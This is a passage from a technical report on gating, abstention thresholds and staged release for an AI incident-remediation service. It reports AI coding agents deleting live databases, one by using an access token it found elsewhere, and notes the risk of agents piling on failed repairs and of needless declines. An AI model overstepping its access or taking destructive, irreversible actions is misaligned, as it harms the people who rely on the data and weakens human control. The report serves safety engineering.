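| Average time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks after a failed health check | 55.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Actions escalated to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

Collateral damage here means the percentage of previously unaffected services that degraded after the repair. GuardedAct cut it by about 80% compared with direct execution. More than half of the reduction came from the restricted list of actions, which alone lowered the rate to 14.2%.

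Some of the remaining gain comes from acting less. If the typed method had escalated a random 35% of its actions, and those actions had then done no harm, its damage rate would have fallen from 14.2% to about 9.2% (14.2% × 0.65). On that assumption, GuardedAct's choice of which actions to escalate accounts for the further fall from 9.2% to 5.2%. This improvement is worthwhile, but much smaller than the headline drop from 25.6% to 5.2%.

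The damage rate also includes harm from the original fault. Direct execution failed to restore the system in 36% of trials, which gave those faults longer to spread to healthy services. Some of its 25.6% damage rate may therefore come from the original faults rather than the repairs. A set of trials with no repair at all would have separated the two.

It is unclear what happened after an escalation. If each trial involved one action, GuardedAct acted on at most 65% of the trials, yet 87.4% recovered. Either people repaired many of the trials it escalated, or GuardedAct moved on to another action. The recovery times leave almost no time for a person to respond, since the typed method took 52.6 seconds and the simulation added 8.2, which accounts for all but 0.6 of GuardedAct's 61.4 seconds.

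Abstention precision is also unknown, because Cai and colleagues don't report how many escalations were necessary. With one action per trial, there were 175 escalations. Suppose GuardedAct's proposals would have failed as often as the typed method's, in 22% of trials, or 110 of 500. System-relative precision would then be between zero, if none of those failures were among the escalated cases, and 110/175, or 63%, if all of them were. Cai and colleagues could have measured it by running the escalated actions too, without endangering anyone's data, because the experiment took place on a test system.

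### Blast radius and rollback confidence

GuardedAct's gate relies on two formulas. The first estimates an action's "blast radius", the harm it might do to other services. For an action *a*:

- *B*(*a*) = sum of *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*|*a*) over the services within three steps of the target

Here *w*(*s*) is the service's traffic weight, and *p*(*s*|*a*) is the share of a simulated minute during which the service is degraded. Three applications might depend on the slow database:

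| Application | Traffic weight | Time degraded | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 1.0 | 30 of 60 seconds | 0.50 |
| Search | 0.5 | 30 of 60 seconds | 0.25 |
| Reports | 0.2 | 60 of 60 seconds | 0.20 |

The restart's blast radius is 0.95. Cai and colleagues call *p* a probability, but it measures duration. A restart certain to interrupt checkout for six seconds gets the same *p* of 0.1 as a restart with a 10% chance of interrupting it for the whole minute and perhaps longer.

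The second formula combines the blast radius with a reversibility score *r*, which is higher for actions that are easier to undo:

- rollback confidence = 1 − (*B*(*a*) ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

GuardedAct runs the action if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. *B*max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions for the current incident, which causes a problem. If the language model proposes only one action, its blast radius is also the largest, the ratio is 1, and the confidence equals *r* whatever the predicted damage. (If the predicted damage is zero, the ratio is 0/0 and the formula gives no answer.)

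Cai and colleagues set one value of *r* for each type of action, using 30 recovery records that people had labelled. The last column follows from their formula.

| Action | Reversibility score | If it is the only candidate | With several candidates, it runs if its blast radius is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Always runs | Any size |
| Limiting requests | 0.45 | Never runs | At most 73% of the largest |
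| Shifting traffic | 0.30 | Never runs | At most 57% of the largest |
| Draining | 0.20 | Never runs | At most 50% of the largest |
| Restart | 0.10 | Never runs | At most 44% of the largest |

When the database restart is the only candidate, its confidence is 0.10, so GuardedAct refers the decision to a person. If the language model adds a much worse alternative with a blast radius of 3.0, the restart's confidence rises to 1 − (0.95 ÷ 3.0) × 0.9 = 0.72, and GuardedAct runs the restart even though it is no safer than before.

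Dividing by a fixed maximum, such as the worst blast radius in the past year, would solve this problem for restarts. It wouldn't help with configuration rollbacks, because confidence can never fall below *r*, so rollbacks need a separate limit on predicted damage. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out in *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's operations, that rolling back is not always safe. When programmers release many changes quickly, returning to an older version may remove security fixes made since.

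Fixed scores also don't reflect current conditions. In Google's system, draining a site may be low-risk when traffic is low but high-risk when regional traffic peaks. A safety layer checks these conditions before each action and can withdraw the agent's permission to act alone, sending the request to an engineer.

When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, their "harm rate" fell from 12% to below 2%, but escalations rose from 5% to 80% and recovery fell from 94% to 65%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Around the default threshold of 0.6, the harm rate is below 4%, but the main results give collateral damage of 5.2%, so the two are presumably different measures. Removing the gate also reduced recovery by 14 to 20 points, even though a threshold of 0.3, which lets all but 5% of actions through, gave the highest recovery. Removing the gate may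 have changed something else in the system.

The sandbox has other limits, most of which Cai and colleagues acknowledge. It needs a complete map of which services depend on which, and it can't catch a harmless-looking repair to the wrong service. All five faults came from one test application, so the 500 trials are weak evidence about other kinds of fault.

### Damage in live systems

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a long outage in October 2025 that several automatic systems made worse. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it began. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on, and an automated program updates the DNS records that other computers use to find it. One copy of the program checked that its plan for the records was newer than the current one, then ran into unusual delays. During those delays, a second copy applied a newer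 plan. The first copy then overwrote that plan with its own older one because its check was out of date. The second copy deleted the older plan in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB without any addresses.

This was routine maintenance by conventional software, not AI. But the same error could affect an incident service that checks a disk, waits 20 minutes in a queue and then restarts the database. The service should check the disk again immediately before the restart.

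Automated remediation, again without AI, did further damage later that morning. AWS's network load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, remove any server that fails a health check. Some new servers failed these checks only because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. The balancers kept removing and restoring working servers, which overloaded the health-check system and triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. Engineers turned the failovers off at 9:36 AM. The healthy servers came back into use and the connection errors stopped, which is good evidence that the remediation had caused the errors.

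Another automatic repair left some databases in Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, unable to answer queries. When login credentials expired on some of Redshift's machines, software tried to replace the machines, but AWS couldn't start new ones at the time, so the databases were stuck halfway through the replacement. DynamoDB's addresses were back by 2:25 AM on 20 October, but AWS didn't finish restoring these databases until 4:05 AM on 21 October. A check five minutes after each attempted replacement would have missed most of that harm.

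The best-known cases of AI agents deleting live data involve coding agents rather than automated remediation. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, describes using Claude Code to move a website in February 2026. His new computer lacked the file that recorded which infrastructure already existed, so the agent created duplicates. While deleting them, it switched to a command that destroys everything listed in the file. By then it had loaded the old computer's copy of the file, which listed the live course platform. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups he had counted on. AWS found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

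Grigorev was supervising the agent and had already interrupted it once that evening. He let the destructive command run because the agent's reason for it sounded logical. He now restores a copy of the database every night to confirm that the backup works. The same test is sensible for any company that classifies a repair as reversible because it has backups.

The other case, also in 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, which relies on the founder's account, the agent found an access token elsewhere and used it to delete the company's live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage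 lasted 30 hours.

The hosting company, Railway, gives its own version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. The Indian Express had reported significant gaps in the data, but Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back.

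Before Railway's change, the same deletion could be undone when made by one route but not the other. A single score for each type of action, like GuardedAct's, can't represent that difference, so the company should score each action together with the tool that carries it out.

### Rare but severe damage

System A did no severe damage in its 880 actions, but that doesn't show that it never will. If each action independently has a probability *p* of causing severe damage, the chance of seeing none in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

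- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 880 actions, the limit is 3/880, or about 0.34%, which would mean three severe failures a month. If only 100 of the actions changed databases, the limit for databases alone is 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 actions without severe damage. At 880 a month, that would take almost three years, and the company will have replaced the service's language model long before then.

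Incidents that share a cause weaken the evidence further. If the 880 actions responded to only 220 separate faults, with four alerts each, the limit is closer to 3/220, or 1.4%.

Averages give little warning of severe damage. One action caused 720 of System B's 726 weighted minutes. If it happened on the last day of the month, System B's average the day before would have been about 0.009 minutes per action, well below System A's 0.025. Even with that action included, the average of 1.04 minutes sounds tolerable. The company should report the worst event next to the average.

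Data on rare events is scarce, so it is safer to limit how much damage any one action can do. After its outage, AWS decided to cap the capacity that one load balancer can remove during a failover. Google wants none of its tools to be able to take down live systems single-handedly, whether a person or an agent is using them. The company could limit the damage even when the incident service makes poor decisions by letting it restart only one web server at a time and reserving irreversible changes for engineers.

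### The harm of waiting

A guard metric for collateral damage makes declining look free, because a service that never acts never damages anything. But customers wait longer for a repair when the service declines needlessly. The company can measure that harm in the same units as the damage:

- harm of waiting = sum of (traffic weight × extra minutes of disruption) over needless abstentions

If a restart would fix a problem in two minutes and an engineer would take 27, each needless abstention adds 25 minutes, or 2.5 weighted minutes at a traffic weight of 0.1.

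| Weighted minutes in the month | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | 22 | 726 |
| Needless waiting | 40 × 2.5 = 100 | 210 × 2.5 = 525 |

System A's needless abstentions harmed customers more than four times as much as its collateral damage did. Making it more cautious could easily do more harm than good, although the right threshold also depends on the cost of engineers' time and of failed repairs. System B has the worse figure in both rows because it was cautious about most incidents but still made one disastrous repair.

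Repairs by people can take hours, as they did in AWS's outage. Engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the DNS fault and another 107 to restore all the records. The system that manages AWS's servers then became overloaded. The engineers had no established recovery procedure for this, so they proceeded carefully and tried several measures. Almost two hours later they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the backlog in a little over an hour. An automatic restart might have saved customers much of that time, or it might have restarted everything at once and made the overload worse.

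The delay also depends on what the service does before it hands over. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning that the Kiro team's agent diagnosed in under 14 minutes. The on-call engineer only had to read the diagnosis and choose what to do next. In Google's test of a similar feature, giving engineers a likely cause and steps to check it cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that assemble the relevant evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they cover. These are Google's own figures, but they suggest that a service can remove a good part of the delay even if it isn't allowed to change anything.

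Companies are giving AI that permission anyway. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports on a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals, in which 28.5% used AI for autonomous actions in networking, up from about 20% in earlier surveys. One analyst told TechTarget that companies will eventually want to remove people from the process because they slow everything down.

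Damage and delay can also make each other worse. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents well, then meet one they can't solve and keep trying repairs that make it worse instead of calling a person. The engineers who eventually step in would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still changing things. This is a prediction, but a limit on failed attempts would be an easy precaution. If the incident service's first restart doesn't help, it could stop, list what it has changed and call the engineer.

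## Setting the decline threshold and deciding on release

The incident service's threshold is the confidence score below which it declines to act, and it largely determines how often the service calls an engineer. Raising the threshold usually increases the share of the service's repairs that succeed.

### When a higher threshold helps

Suppose the service drafts repairs for 400 incidents, with 100 in each of four confidence bands.

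| Confidence band | Repairs that would work | Accuracy if the service acts on this band and those above |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 87% |
| Third | 95% | 90% |
| Highest | 85% | 85% |

Declining the two lowest bands raises accuracy on the cases the system acts on from 80% to 90%. If it also declines the third band, accuracy falls to 85%, because the repairs in that band were the most likely to work.

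*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy on acted cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the score has no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of scores where the system is right more often than it is above that range, like the third band here. A score has no inversion zones if a case with higher confidence is always at least as likely to succeed.

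To check this, the company can sort past incidents into score bands and look for a band that does better than those above it. None of these incidents should have been used to build the score, and each band should contain enough of them. With 20 incidents in each band instead of 100, the top two bands would differ by only two failed repairs, which could easily be chance.

Doku ran this check on a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways and found no inversions. The table shows the results at several thresholds. The last column is system-relative abstention precision, calculated from the other two with the formula for risk–coverage curves.

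| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on acted cases | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% | Undefined |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | 66% |

As the threshold rises, accuracy improves but abstention precision gets worse. This happens with any score that ranks cases well, because each increase makes the system decline cases that are less risky than those it already declines. A team whose only target is abstention precision therefore has a reason to set the threshold too low.

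#### When the score measures the wrong thing

Doku distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when the service has never repaired a certain kind of database. Contextual uncertainty comes from circumstances the score leaves out, as when an upgrade has changed how a familiar database behaves. A score based on the number of past repairs can detect only structural uncertainty. After the upgrade, the score would still be high for the databases the service has restarted most often.

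Doku tested such a score on predictions of film ratings, using the number of earlier ratings as confidence. For users new to the system, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the system declined up to 25% of predictions. On ratings made later than the training data, the error first fell from 1.027 to 1.021, then rose to 1.035, which was worse than declining nothing. These differences are small, since declining at random moved the error by up to 0.003. A different score, based on how much five models disagreed, worked better on the same later ratings, cutting the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

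An inversion can also come from a badly built score. In Doku's data on online advertising, a score with hand-picked weights ranked sessions with a 9.3% purchase rate below sessions with a 6.9% rate. A model trained on the same information ranked them correctly. A better score is therefore worth trying before giving up on a threshold.

Choosing the threshold from costs requires scores that match actual success rates, as well as good ranking. If a wrong restart costs 20 times as much as a call, then under Chow's rule the service should restart a database only when the chance of success is at least 95%. If repairs with a score of 0.95 work only 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.95 accepts repairs with a 10% chance of failure, twice the acceptable risk. The company can avoid relying on the scores as probabilities by counting failures at each candidate threshold.

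### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

If the company tries 50 thresholds on the same incidents and keeps the one with the best failure record, some of that record is luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv addressed this in 2017 with a method for choosing a threshold. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes the method as keeping the error rate on cases the system acts on below a target with a stated probability.

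Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, use a simple version with two separate sets of data. Applied to the incident service, it has five steps:

1. Fix the highest acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and the acceptable chance of approving a threshold that exceeds it, such as 5%.
2. Randomly divide labelled incidents into a development set and a calibration set.
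3. On the development set, find the threshold with the highest coverage whose error rate is within the target.
4. On the calibration set, count the incidents the service would act on at that threshold, *m*, and the errors among them, *k*.
5. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest error rate that would still produce *k* or fewer errors in *m* actions 5% of the time. If the bound is within the target, use the threshold. Otherwise, decline everything.

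Suppose the company chose System A's threshold using earlier incidents and uses this month's for calibration. System A made 62 errors in 880 actions, an error rate of 7.0% with an upper bound of 8.6%. The threshold therefore meets a 10% target but not an 8% target. With only seven errors in 100 actions, the upper bound would be 12.7%, and the threshold would fail both targets.

The fifth step prevents the company from trying another threshold on the same calibration set after a failure. To search many thresholds on one set, it would need a much stricter test for each. Bourigault and colleagues compared the two approaches on maths problems, where the system answered only if a formal proof checker gave enough support. With 125 candidate thresholds, none passed the stricter tests in any of 20 random divisions of the data, whereas the two-set method found a passing threshold in 12 of the 20.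 When a better model translated the problems for the checker, a threshold passed even the stricter tests in 17 of 20. If a company's thresholds keep failing, improving the score may therefore help more than collecting more data.

The guarantee assumes that future incidents come from the same population as the calibration set and are independent of one another. It no longer holds when the company updates the service or replaces its databases. It also covers only the error rate, not how much damage each error does. Since a service that declines everything meets any error-rate target, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* adds a minimum coverage to the requirement.

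### Declining bugs at Google

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested a threshold on an agent that repairs software bugs at Google. The agent made 20 attempts at each of 174 bugs reported by people. For 27% of the bugs, at least one attempt passed a test that the agent hadn't seen.

A language model then read each bug report and estimated the agent's chance of success, without looking at the code. If the estimate was below 0.5, the agent declined the bug. This raised the success rate of a single attempt from 11.3% to 21.1%. Cambronero and colleagues don't list the right and needless abstentions, but their published rates imply these counts:

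| | No attempt worked | At least one attempt worked |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 106 | 30 |
| Attempted | 21 | 17 |

Abstention precision was therefore 106/136, or 78%. That is only slightly better than declining at random, which would give 73%. The agent declined 30 of the 47 bugs it could have fixed, an over-abstention rate of 64%.

The label overstates the agent's ability, however, because it counts a bug as fixable even if 19 of 20 attempts failed. Scoring each abstention by the chance that a single attempt would fail gives a precision of about 91%, compared with 89% for declining at random. Both figures are higher than under the original label, but the advantage over chance remains small.

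Abstention was still useful because declining a bug does little harm. A programmer fixes it, as would have happened without the agent, whereas a bad patch wastes a reviewer's time. Assuming every attempt produces a patch, abstention would reduce the number of patches reviewers read for each one that works from about nine to about five.

A second filter judged the finished patches. With both filters at their strictest, 53% of the remaining patches worked, but they covered only 12 bugs. A looser setting left 25 bugs and a success rate of 35%. The strictest patch filter alone reached only 29%, so declining bugs beforehand raised the success rate above what checking patches achieved alone. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that showing a model a patch biases it toward accepting the patch.

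The reports the agent accepted averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for those it declined. Some of the 30 fixable bugs may have had reports that lacked detail, in which case asking for more could have been better than handing them over. The incident service could also ask for more detail when an alert doesn't name the affected database.

### Stating the threshold to the model

A language model may have no separate confidence score to threshold. The company could instead tell it how costly mistakes are and let it decide. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose doing this in tests. The instructions state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that the answer is correct:

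- expected score of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, apparently by mistake.)

Ordinary scoring sets *t* = 0, so a wrong answer loses no points and a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. They argue that this rewards models for guessing, and want existing tests to adopt stated thresholds so that developers no longer get lower scores for models that abstain when uncertain.

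The scoring rule is Chow's rule in another form. If a service assigns a loss of 1 to declining and 20 to a wrong restart, *t* is 0.95 and the penalty is 19 points. A wrong restart then scores 20 points less than a correct one, and an abstention scores 1 point less.

#### Whether models follow it

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models apply the stated threshold. The main test used short factual questions and four small open models, each at three stages of training (12 versions in total). The prompts used an equivalent scoring rule in which an abstention earns *t* points and a wrong answer earns none.

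At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points. One version was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, declining some at one threshold but answering them at a stricter one.

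The models were already declining over 90% of questions, so they had little room to abstain more. That doesn't explain the whole result, because four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the same line, and their abstention rates also barely changed with the threshold.

The models may not have had a good estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon also gave them the probability that their answer was right. They then only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

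A system can also get respectable abstention precision by declining almost everything, without judging which cases to decline. One of the models, OLMo 3, abstained on about 97% of questions at *t* = 0.5. When it had to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so its system-relative abstention precision was about 68%, close to System A's.

These results come from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Moon reports that in a later test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more as *t* rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

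Training may help models adjust their abstentions to a threshold in the prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method meant to teach this. Moon's training results were fragile. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share answered to over 90%.

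The company can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert that judgement into a probability, and let a program decide whether to answer or abstain. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This approach scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but only slightly better at the higher thresholds. When the labelled questions came from a different data set, it sometimes scored worse than abstaining on everything, so a company that uses an external threshold should calibrate it on its own incidents. A company that puts the threshold in the prompt should test several values and confirm that coverage falls as the threshold rises.

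### Comparing the two systems by cost

System A declined 120 incidents and took 62 wrong actions, while System B declined 300 and took 49. If declining costs 1 and a wrong action costs *c*, their monthly costs are:

- System A = 120 + 62*c*
- System B = 300 + 49*c*

| Cost of a wrong action | System A | System B | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 430 | 545 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 740 | 790 | 1,000 |
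| 14 | 988 | 986 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,360 | 1,280 | 1,000 |

The system with higher abstention precision isn't always better. System B makes 180 more calls than System A and takes 13 fewer wrong actions, so it is better when a wrong action is worse than 180/13, or about 14, calls. If a wrong action is as bad as 20 calls, System B is better, although its abstention precision is 30.0% and System A's is 66.7%.

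At that cost, both systems are worse than a service that declines everything. Each gets 7% of its actions wrong, so an average action costs 0.07 × 20 = 1.4, which is more than the call it saves. System B is the cheapest of the three options only when the cost of an error is in a narrow range around 14.

If a wrong action costs 20, the company should raise the threshold before choosing between the two systems. Suppose System A also declines its 100 riskiest actions, 30 of which were wrong. It would then have 220 abstentions and 32 wrong actions, and its cost would fall from 1,360 to 860. Its system-relative abstention precision would also fall, from 68% to 51%, because 70 of the new abstentions were needless. The change is still worthwhile because one wrong restart costs as much as 20 calls.

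The cost at which System B becomes cheaper than System A is also uncertain. If the two systems had handled separate samples of incidents, the 95% interval for the difference in wrong actions would run from 7 more for System B to 33 fewer. With 33 fewer, System B would become cheaper at a cost of about 5.5. If it took more wrong actions than System A, it would never be cheaper. Comparing the two systems incident by incident, as with recall, would narrow the interval.

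A single value of *c* also treats all wrong actions as equally bad. At *c* = 20, System B's advantage is only 80, and it would disappear if the repair that took down 15 services were 80 worse than the formula assumes.

### What a new version has to prove

The cost comparison can show which version seems better on past incidents. Before replacing the old version, the company also needs evidence that the new one doesn't cause unacceptable harm. Companies that run websites and apps commonly get this evidence by randomly giving some users a new version and others the old one, then comparing a target metric and several guard metrics, usually called guardrail metrics.

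*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule used at Spotify. A team that wants people to play more music might use podcast listening as a guardrail, to check that the extra music doesn't replace podcasts. Spotify uses four types of metric, and the last column lists suggested equivalents for the incident service.

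| Type of metric | Requirement for release | Incident service |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one is significantly better | Cost per 1,000 incidents |
| Guardrail | All are shown to be no worse than a set margin | Harmful actions per 1,000 incidents; over-abstention rate |
| Deterioration | None is significantly worse | Time to recovery; missed abstentions |
| Quality | No sign that the experiment itself is faulty | Equal shares of incidents; reviewers catch inserted errors equally often for both versions |

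Cost is a safer success metric than abstention precision, since precision can improve while costs rise. If the company uses precision instead, it should make cost a guardrail. A clear change in the override rate should pause the release until someone has explained it, but the rate shouldn't be a guardrail, because reviewers' mistakes can move it in either direction.

#### The non-inferiority test

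A non-inferiority test asks whether the data rule out harm beyond a margin. Suppose the company will accept at most 10 additional harmful actions per 1,000 incidents. It compares the margin with the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval, where *p* is each version's rate of harmful actions and *n* its number of incidents:

- upper limit = *p*(new) − *p*(old) + 1.645 × √(*p*(new)(1 − *p*(new))/*n*(new) + *p*(old)(1 − *p*(old))/*n*(old))

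Suppose the old version takes 22 harmful actions in 1,000 incidents and the new one takes 24. The upper limit on the increase is 13 harmful actions per 1,000 incidents, so the new version fails. With the same rates over 3,000 incidents each, the limit falls to 8.4 and the new version passes.

An ordinary significance test would have found no significant difference in either case, and a careless team might take that as proof of safety. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) calculate what happens when an update does four times as much harm as the company can tolerate, but the evaluation is noisy. A rule that releases any update without proven harm lets this one through 56% of the time, whereas a non-inferiority test does so less than 0.1% of the time. Having less data makes it easier for an update to pass the first rule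 and harder for it to pass the non-inferiority test.

Checking more groups can make the careless rule even more likely to release a harmful update. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that slightly exceeded the tolerance in one group of cases. The careless rule released it 92.7% of the time with one group to check and 99.7% of the time with 32, because correcting for 32 tests made harm harder to prove in any of them. The non-inferiority test released it 2.6% of the time. The company can therefore require separate passes for databases and web servers without making each test stricter.

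Requiring a new version to pass many guardrails makes it harder for a good version to succeed. If the guardrails are independent and each has an 80% chance of passing when the new version is equally safe, three guardrails will all pass 51% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that with ten, the chance is below 11%. It is therefore better to use a few guardrails with enough data than a long list.

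The main obstacle for an incident service is collecting enough data. With a margin of 10, a new version that is as safe as the old one would need about 2,700 incidents to have an 80% chance of passing, and the old version would need the same number. That is more than five months of work. A margin of 20 would reduce the total to about 1,300 incidents, but it could let the damage nearly double. The company may reasonably prefer to keep the narrow margin and update less often.

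Comparing the two versions is also harder than with music listeners, because both versions repair the same systems. If a restart by the old version causes an incident that goes to the new version, the incident may be counted against the new version. Assigning whole groups of connected services to one version reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

Small losses can also add up. If each of three releases uses the full margin of 10, the third may cause 30 more harmful actions per 1,000 incidents than the version the company started with. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes comparing each update with a fixed reference version and testing any change of reference separately, which keeps the total permitted loss visible.

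### Staged release and stopping

A non-inferiority test needs thousands of incidents, and a dangerous version could do a lot of harm before it finishes. The company should therefore start with a few low-risk incidents and expand in stages:

1. **Preparation.** Freeze the new version and write down the metrics, margins, stages and stopping conditions. Test the procedure for returning to the old version.
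2. **Shadow mode.** The new version decides on real incidents but carries out no repairs. This reveals its coverage and its new abstentions.
3. **Limited trial.** It handles 100 randomly chosen incidents, with permission to make only reversible repairs.
4. **Comparison.** It handles half of all incidents until both versions have reached the sample size for the non-inferiority test.
5. **Release.** It takes over if it has met every requirement. The old version remains available.

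The new version must not change during the trial, or the company would release something it hadn't tested. Lonkar makes this point about agents that rewrite their own prompts or memory, and it also applies to a service that stores engineers' corrections for later use.

Each stage needs a stopping condition and a named person with the authority to stop it. For the limited trial, the company could stop at the sixth harmful action. A version with the usual rate of 2.2% would reach six harmful actions within 100 incidents about 2% of the time, whereas a version with a rate of 10% would do so 94% of the time. The company can safely check this count after every incident, unlike an ordinary 95% interval, because these probabilities already cover the whole stage.

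A repair outside the permitted list, any loss of data, or an outage of a critical service should stop the trial immediately. Even an immediate stop may come too late to prevent lasting damage, such as a deleted database, because restoring the old configuration doesn't reverse actions already taken outside it, as Lonkar notes.

Declining too many cases can also be a reason to stop the rollout. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, lists unusual patterns of refusal among the things to monitor after release. If the new version suddenly declines half the incidents, it may cause no collateral damage, but the on-call engineers may fall hours behind.

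When a trial is inconclusive, *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, sends the result to a person instead of blocking the release automatically. Zhang and colleagues keep the old version, which is the safer default for a service that can take down live databases. However, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on images of handwritten digits, there was never enough data to approve an update, even though the updates in one set of runs had improved average accuracy.

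#### Reading the metrics together

A change in one metric can have several causes, and the others help to separate them.

| What changed | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides, more damage | Reviewers are missing bad repairs | Stop the rollout and test the reviewers with inserted errors |
| More overrides, same damage, reviewers catch more inserted errors | Reviewers have improved, for instance because of a better screen | Stay at the current stage and estimate wrong actions again |
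| Higher abstention precision, higher coverage, more damage | The service now declines only obvious dangers | Reject the version or raise its threshold |
| Lower abstention precision, lower coverage, less damage | The service has become more cautious | Compare the cost of the extra calls with the harm avoided |
| Lower abstention precision, same recall and over-abstention rate | Should-decline cases have become rarer | Leave the threshold alone |
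| Higher accuracy on acted cases, lower coverage, higher total cost | The service is declining too many easy incidents | Lower the threshold |
| More damage, but only for one type of repair | A fault in that repair, or a change in the systems it affects | Withdraw permission for that repair |

The first combination is the most dangerous because a falling override rate looks like success. Suppose that after an update, reversals fall from 31 to 15 while harmful actions rise from 22 to 35. The engineers now catch 4 of 20 inserted errors, down from 10. Dividing reversals by the catch rate gives an estimate of about 75 wrong actions, compared with 62 before. That estimate is rough, but the company can stop the rollout without a better one because 35 harmful actions exceeds the 32 its margin allows.
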